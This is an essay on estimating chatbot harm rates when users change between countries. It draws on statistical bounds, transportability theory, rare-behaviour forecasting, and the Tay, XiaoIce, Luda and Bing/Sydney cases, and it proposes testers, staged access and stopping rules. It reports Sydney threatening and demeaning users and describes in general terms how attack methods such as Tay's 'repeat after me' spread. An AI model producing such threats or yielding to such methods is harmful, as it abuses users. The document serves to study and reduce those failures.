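If the shares change but the rates stay the same in the new population, the developer can put the new shares into the same formula. This is called reweighting, and it works only if the developer has seen enough conversations of every kind to estimate each rate.

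### An invented example

Suppose ordinary users never get a harmful output from a chatbot. In its first country, 1 conversation in 100,000 is hostile, and 5 percent of hostile conversations succeed in producing a harmful output. The developer then releases the same chatbot in a second country, where 1 conversation in 1,000 is hostile. Later, someone there publishes a method that raises the success rate to 80 percent.

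| Per million conversations | Hostile conversations | Success rate | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Second country | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Second country, after the method spreads | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |

With 0.5 harmful outputs expected in the first million conversations, the chance of having none is e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent. If 100 developers released equally flawed chatbots in countries like the first, about 61 would have no harmful outputs after a million conversations each.

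By the rule of three, such a developer could claim a harm rate of at most 3 per million. That claim would be correct in the first country, where the true rate is 0.5 per million. In the second country, the true rate is about 17 times that bound, and after the method spreads it is more than 260 times as high as the bound.

A developer that had identified the ten hostile conversations could make a better estimate. Ten failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, at the same 95 percent level. If the developer expected 1,000 hostile conversations per million in the second country, it would plan for up to 260 harmful outputs. The actual number was 50, well within that limit, so reweighting would have given a useful warning before anything had gone wrong.

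But 800 is far above 260. The published method changed how often an attack succeeds, which no calculation from the earlier attempts could have allowed for. Tay's users changed in a similar way on its first evening, when they went from trying things at random to using a command that worked.

### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers call a component "proven in use" when they rely on its operating history as evidence that it is safe enough for a new installation. This evidence is strong for a valve that will handle the same liquid at the same pressure, and weaker if either changes.

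Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how much weaker a safe record is as evidence when the conditions of use change. They were considering computer systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, engineers tested one such system in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000.

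According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the international safety standard IEC 61508 makes five assumptions about tests of this kind: the tests have the same distribution as real use, they are statistically independent, there is an adequate way to detect failures, there are more than 100 tests, and none fail.

A reactor's protection system can come close to meeting these conditions. It resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and engineers can easily tell whether the reactor shut down when it should have. Chatbots meet the conditions much less well. People tell one another what worked, a vile reply may go unreported, and two readers may disagree about whether a reply is vile. Unlike a burst pipe, a user can also search for the one case that the developers forgot to test.

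Bishop and Povyakalo divide the situations a system faces into classes and examine the effect of changing their shares. In their approximation, the upper bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of any class's new share to its old one. In the invented example, the hostile share rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 100, so the bound rises from 3 to 300 per million. This is slightly higher than the 260 calculated above because the approximation is conservative.

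They also give a numerical example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, where the rarest class got only six tests. If real use has the same mix as the tests, the 95 percent bound is about 1 failure in 1,000. If the rarest class makes up 10.2 percent of real use instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000.

An extra 300 tests on the rarest class, a 10 percent increase in testing, would keep the bound to about 2.2 in 1,000. Another 3,000 tests with the original mix would help far less, because only about six of them would come from that class. Similarly, a chatbot developer can run many more hostile conversations before entering a market where they may be common, since another million friendly ones would mostly confirm what the developer already knows.

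If a class of situations was never tested, the ratio has no finite value, and the only limit on harm is how often those situations arise. If nothing like Tay's "repeat after me" command was ever tested with XiaoIce, XiaoIce's record was consistent with a 100% success rate for attempts to abuse the command.

### Different people or different behavior

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim address the general problem in *External Validity* (2015). They call a causal effect transportable if researchers who measured it by experiment in one population can work out what it would be in another, where they can only observe. The researchers draw a diagram of which variables affect which and mark where the two populations differ. They then use a set of rules to determine whether the transfer is possible and what they would have to measure in each population.

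*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) illustrates this with three differences between populations, and each has a counterpart for chatbots.

In the first case, the populations differ only in their mix of ages. The move from the first country to the second in the invented example is the same, with hostility in place of age, until someone publishes a method. A developer that knows the harm rate for each kind of user can estimate the overall rate in the new population by reweighting those rates to match its mix of users.

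In the second, the populations have the same mix of ages, but something related to age differs. Similarly, two countries could have equally many hostile users, but those in one country might swear a lot while those in the other stay polite. A developer that used swearing to estimate hostility would wrongly conclude that the threat differed, and reweighting would make its forecast worse. This mistake is realistic, because Microsoft's developers counted swearing among the signs of an undesirable user when they designed XiaoIce's persona.

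In the third case, the populations respond differently to what is being studied. Releasing a chatbot may prompt a few jokes in one country and an organized campaign in another. A census of the second country's internet users taken before the launch would not reveal this, because the campaign is a reaction to the launch. To find out, the developer has to release the chatbot to at least some of those users or find a similar product already released there.

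This approach is useful because it makes people state what they assume is the same in both populations. XiaoIce's success seems weaker evidence about Tay once someone has to write down the assumption that American users will make the same kinds of request, equally often and with equal success. But the approach cannot show a developer which diagram is right. Somebody at Microsoft would still have had to suspect that Americans on Twitter might respond differently and include that difference in the diagram.

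### Forecasting rare replies

A small test can miss a rare fault even if the users never change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such faults from tests in which none has appeared.

A language model can answer the same message differently each time. A request for dangerous instructions may get a refusal 998 times out of 1,000 and the instructions twice. The request's elicitation probability is the share of attempts that produce the instructions, 0.2 percent here. A tester who sends each request once will usually record a refusal and can't tell from it how likely the model was to answer.

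The method has four steps:

1. Collect a test set of requests, such as 1,000 attempts to get the recipe for a poison gas.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one, either by sending it many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). Then fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
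4. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst request in 100,000 would be.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of measurements. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line here.

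Researchers tested the method on several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Another version of Claude, trained to be helpful without refusing, wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Forecasts of the risk from the worst request were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give a developer false confidence.

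Many weak requests can add up to a large risk. If 20,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. A person who keeps asking may therefore get a harmful answer without finding an effective way to ask for it.

The forecasts assume that later requests will be of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the test requests. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of requests, up to a thousandfold. Their simulated attackers did not change their approach after a refusal, though the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may. They suggest that data from past use or a small public test can make the test requests more like the later ones, but this doesn't help when requests change over time.

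Luda's 410-fold growth after Scatter Lab's pilot was within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. A forecast of this kind might therefore have helped the company predict rare replies to messages like those its pilot users wrote, but it could not have covered euphemisms that users invented later.

### Microsoft's trials of its Bing chatbot

Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing as a limited preview in early February 2023. Within days, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him, that he was not happily married and that its name was Sydney. Microsoft had already been testing a chatbot called Sydney abroad. The company told reporters that it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) adds that public tests followed in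 a small number of countries from 2021.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, at first described those trials as a safe record. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes him as writing that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining".

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude when compared to a robot named Sophia. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the users were talking about and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

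Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic (Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*), but they probably were. The programmer Simon Willison, who linked to the thread on his blog, pointed out that it dated from a week before the release of ChatGPT, so its author could not have copied the style from the February news (Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*). Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Bloomberg (2023) also traced complaints on the forum back to November and reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix such replies. If that is right, some people at the company knew about the problem while the executive in charge did not.

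Parakhin's mistake was partly one of counting. The number of complaints a company counts depends on how often harmful replies occur, how often users report them, and how often those reports reach someone who understands them. Suppose that only 1 in 100 threatening replies leads to a complaint that the company notices. After 100 such replies, the chance that it had noticed no complaints would still be about 37 percent. A million conversations without a noticed complaint would then support an upper bound on the rate of threatening replies of only 3 in 10,000, not 3 in a million.

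The system had also changed during the trials. Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* cites unnamed sources who said that early versions had "far less personality" until late 2022. OpenAI had given Microsoft a much stronger model that summer, and in March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Fortune (2023). Much of the record from Parakhin's quiet year therefore probably came from a different chatbot with less personality.

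It is less clear which model sent the threatening replies in November. Bloomberg described it as an older model, but *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them or getting clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI (Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026)). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, also mentions a test of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. If GPT-4 sent the November replies, Microsoft had a warning about nearly the same system it released to the rest of the world less than three months later.

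The Bing trials are almost the reverse of the move from XiaoIce to Tay, because users in one country ran into trouble that users elsewhere would meet later. A failure with one population is generally better evidence about another population than a success is. A thousand pleasant conversations in India do not prove that the system can't produce threats, but one authentic threatening reply there proves that it can, and that remains relevant to users elsewhere unless the system changes.

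Bing's behavior also didn't depend on users who meant harm. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of the preview, Microsoft explained that the chatbot could take on an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, partly because it tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft told users that most of them would not run into this. That was probably true, but the company admitted more than one million people to the preview in two weeks, so even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean more than 100 people.

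Microsoft responded by limiting sessions to five questions, a limit it soon raised to six. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, it removed a dangerous class from use instead of trying to make that class safe. This can work quickly when the developer can recognize the class, which is easy for long conversations but not for hostile ones.

### Whether developers have any choice but to extrapolate

A developer could reasonably object that every launch involves new users. Nobody can test a chatbot on people before they have used it, and if a safe record with one population were no evidence about another, no company could release a chatbot. Microsoft made a version of this argument about Bing, writing that the work "can't be done solely in the lab." Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said of Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab."

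The objection is right about extrapolation in general. XiaoIce's record was good evidence that ordinary users would not constantly receive abuse from a similar chatbot, and a developer would be foolish to ignore it. But the extrapolations in these cases depended on particular premises that the developers could have examined. Microsoft could have discovered Bing's threats without a lab by reading its support forum, because users in India had already encountered them.

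A developer that enters a new country with a thousand users relies on its old record much less than one that admits a million in two weeks. A developer can replace the old record with evidence about the new population by recruiting testers there, widening access in stages, and monitoring the chatbot under a rule for when to stop it.

### Testers from the new population

A developer can learn about hostile users far more efficiently from hostile attempts by recruited testers than from ordinary traffic. Suppose a developer expects up to 1 in 1,000 conversations to be hostile and wants to be 95 percent confident that the harm rate from them is below 1 in 100,000 conversations overall. It then has to show that fewer than 1 percent of hostile conversations succeed, which takes about 300 failed attempts in a row. In a country where 1 conversation in 100,000 is hostile, the developer would need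 about 30 million ordinary conversations to observe 300 hostile ones.

The testers should come from the population the chatbot will serve, because they know its insults, euphemisms and taboos, which translated test prompts can miss. They should also be free to share what they find, as people on message boards do, because 300 failed attempts to make the chatbot misbehave would be much weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests if they all relied on the same few ideas.

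A tester paid for an afternoon's work may give up long before a hostile user who wants to impress a message board. Jones and colleagues also warn that a deliberate search for faults can turn up a bizarre request that no real user would send, or miss a common one because the testers were looking in the wrong place. A developer should probably treat a successful attack as strong evidence of a fault, and a run of failed attacks as weaker evidence that there is none.

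### Staged access

Real users remove some of that artificiality. In the second country of the invented example, where 1 conversation in 1,000 is hostile, the first 10,000 conversations would include about ten hostile ones, as many as a million conversations in the first country. A developer can therefore learn as much about hostile users from a small release to the right people as from a much larger one elsewhere. The chance of a clean record after those 10,000 conversations would still be 61 percent. After 100,000 it would be below 1 percent, so the developer would almost certainly have found the fault before admitting everyone.

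A chatbot's safe record with early users can support confidence about later users only if the two groups are similar. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) studies how past safe operation can support confidence in autonomous vehicles. Its basic model treats each demand on the vehicle as an independent trial with the same probability of a mishap. But people who join a waiting list for a new chatbot are likely to be enthusiasts, and trolls may not bother with it until it is famous. The probability of harm could then rise just as the developer is gaining confidence.

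The stages should therefore differ in kind as well as size. A developer might first admit people by invitation, then let anyone join, and only then make replies public, with time between stages for users to discover methods and share them. Scatter Lab used stages when it relaunched Luda in 2022. Bing's preview was also staged, but its first stage was large and included users from 169 countries, so faults that appeared in one place were reported worldwide.

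### Monitoring with a stopping rule

Testers and early users cannot reveal a method that nobody has invented yet. To catch new methods, a developer has to monitor the chatbot after its release and decide beforehand under what conditions to take it offline.

In the second country of the example, a chatbot with 6,000 conversations an hour, close to Tay's pace of tweeting, would produce about 0.3 harmful outputs an hour before the method spreads and about 4.8 afterward. If the developer paused the chatbot whenever reviewers confirmed three harmful outputs within the same clock hour, it would pause unnecessarily about once every 12 days and have an 86 percent chance of catching the surge within its first full hour. With a threshold of two, the developer would catch the surge sooner but make many more unnecessary pauses.

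Tay stayed online for about four hours after someone posted instructions for abusing it. Even a crude rule for taking it offline could have ended this much sooner, if Microsoft had given someone the authority to apply it at eight in the evening. Setting the threshold in advance matters because people who have just launched a product have strong reasons to explain away the first few bad replies. Parakhin was initially confident that nobody had complained, which suggests how easily a company can overlook such replies.

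A stopping rule also depends on how many harmful outputs reviewers notice. If they notice only 1 in 10, the surge in the example would look like about 0.5 an hour and would rarely trigger the rule. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring how close the model comes to a harmful answer as well as whether it gives one. A rising elicitation probability could warn the developer before the first harmful output, and the forecast would adjust as users changed their requests.

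Monitoring cannot prevent the harm that triggers it. That may be acceptable if a companion chatbot gives three rude replies before the developer discovers a fault, but not if a chatbot gives three sets of instructions for making a poison gas. For harm of that kind, a developer has to rely mainly on what it can learn before release.

Fixing any fault the developer finds changes the system. Bishop and Povyakalo note that engineers who find a failure in a reactor's protection software have to correct it and restart the tests from zero. A company that adjusts its chatbot every day cannot realistically do that, but it can at least rerun its hostile tests after each change and stop counting months without incidents on last year's chatbot as experience with the current one.
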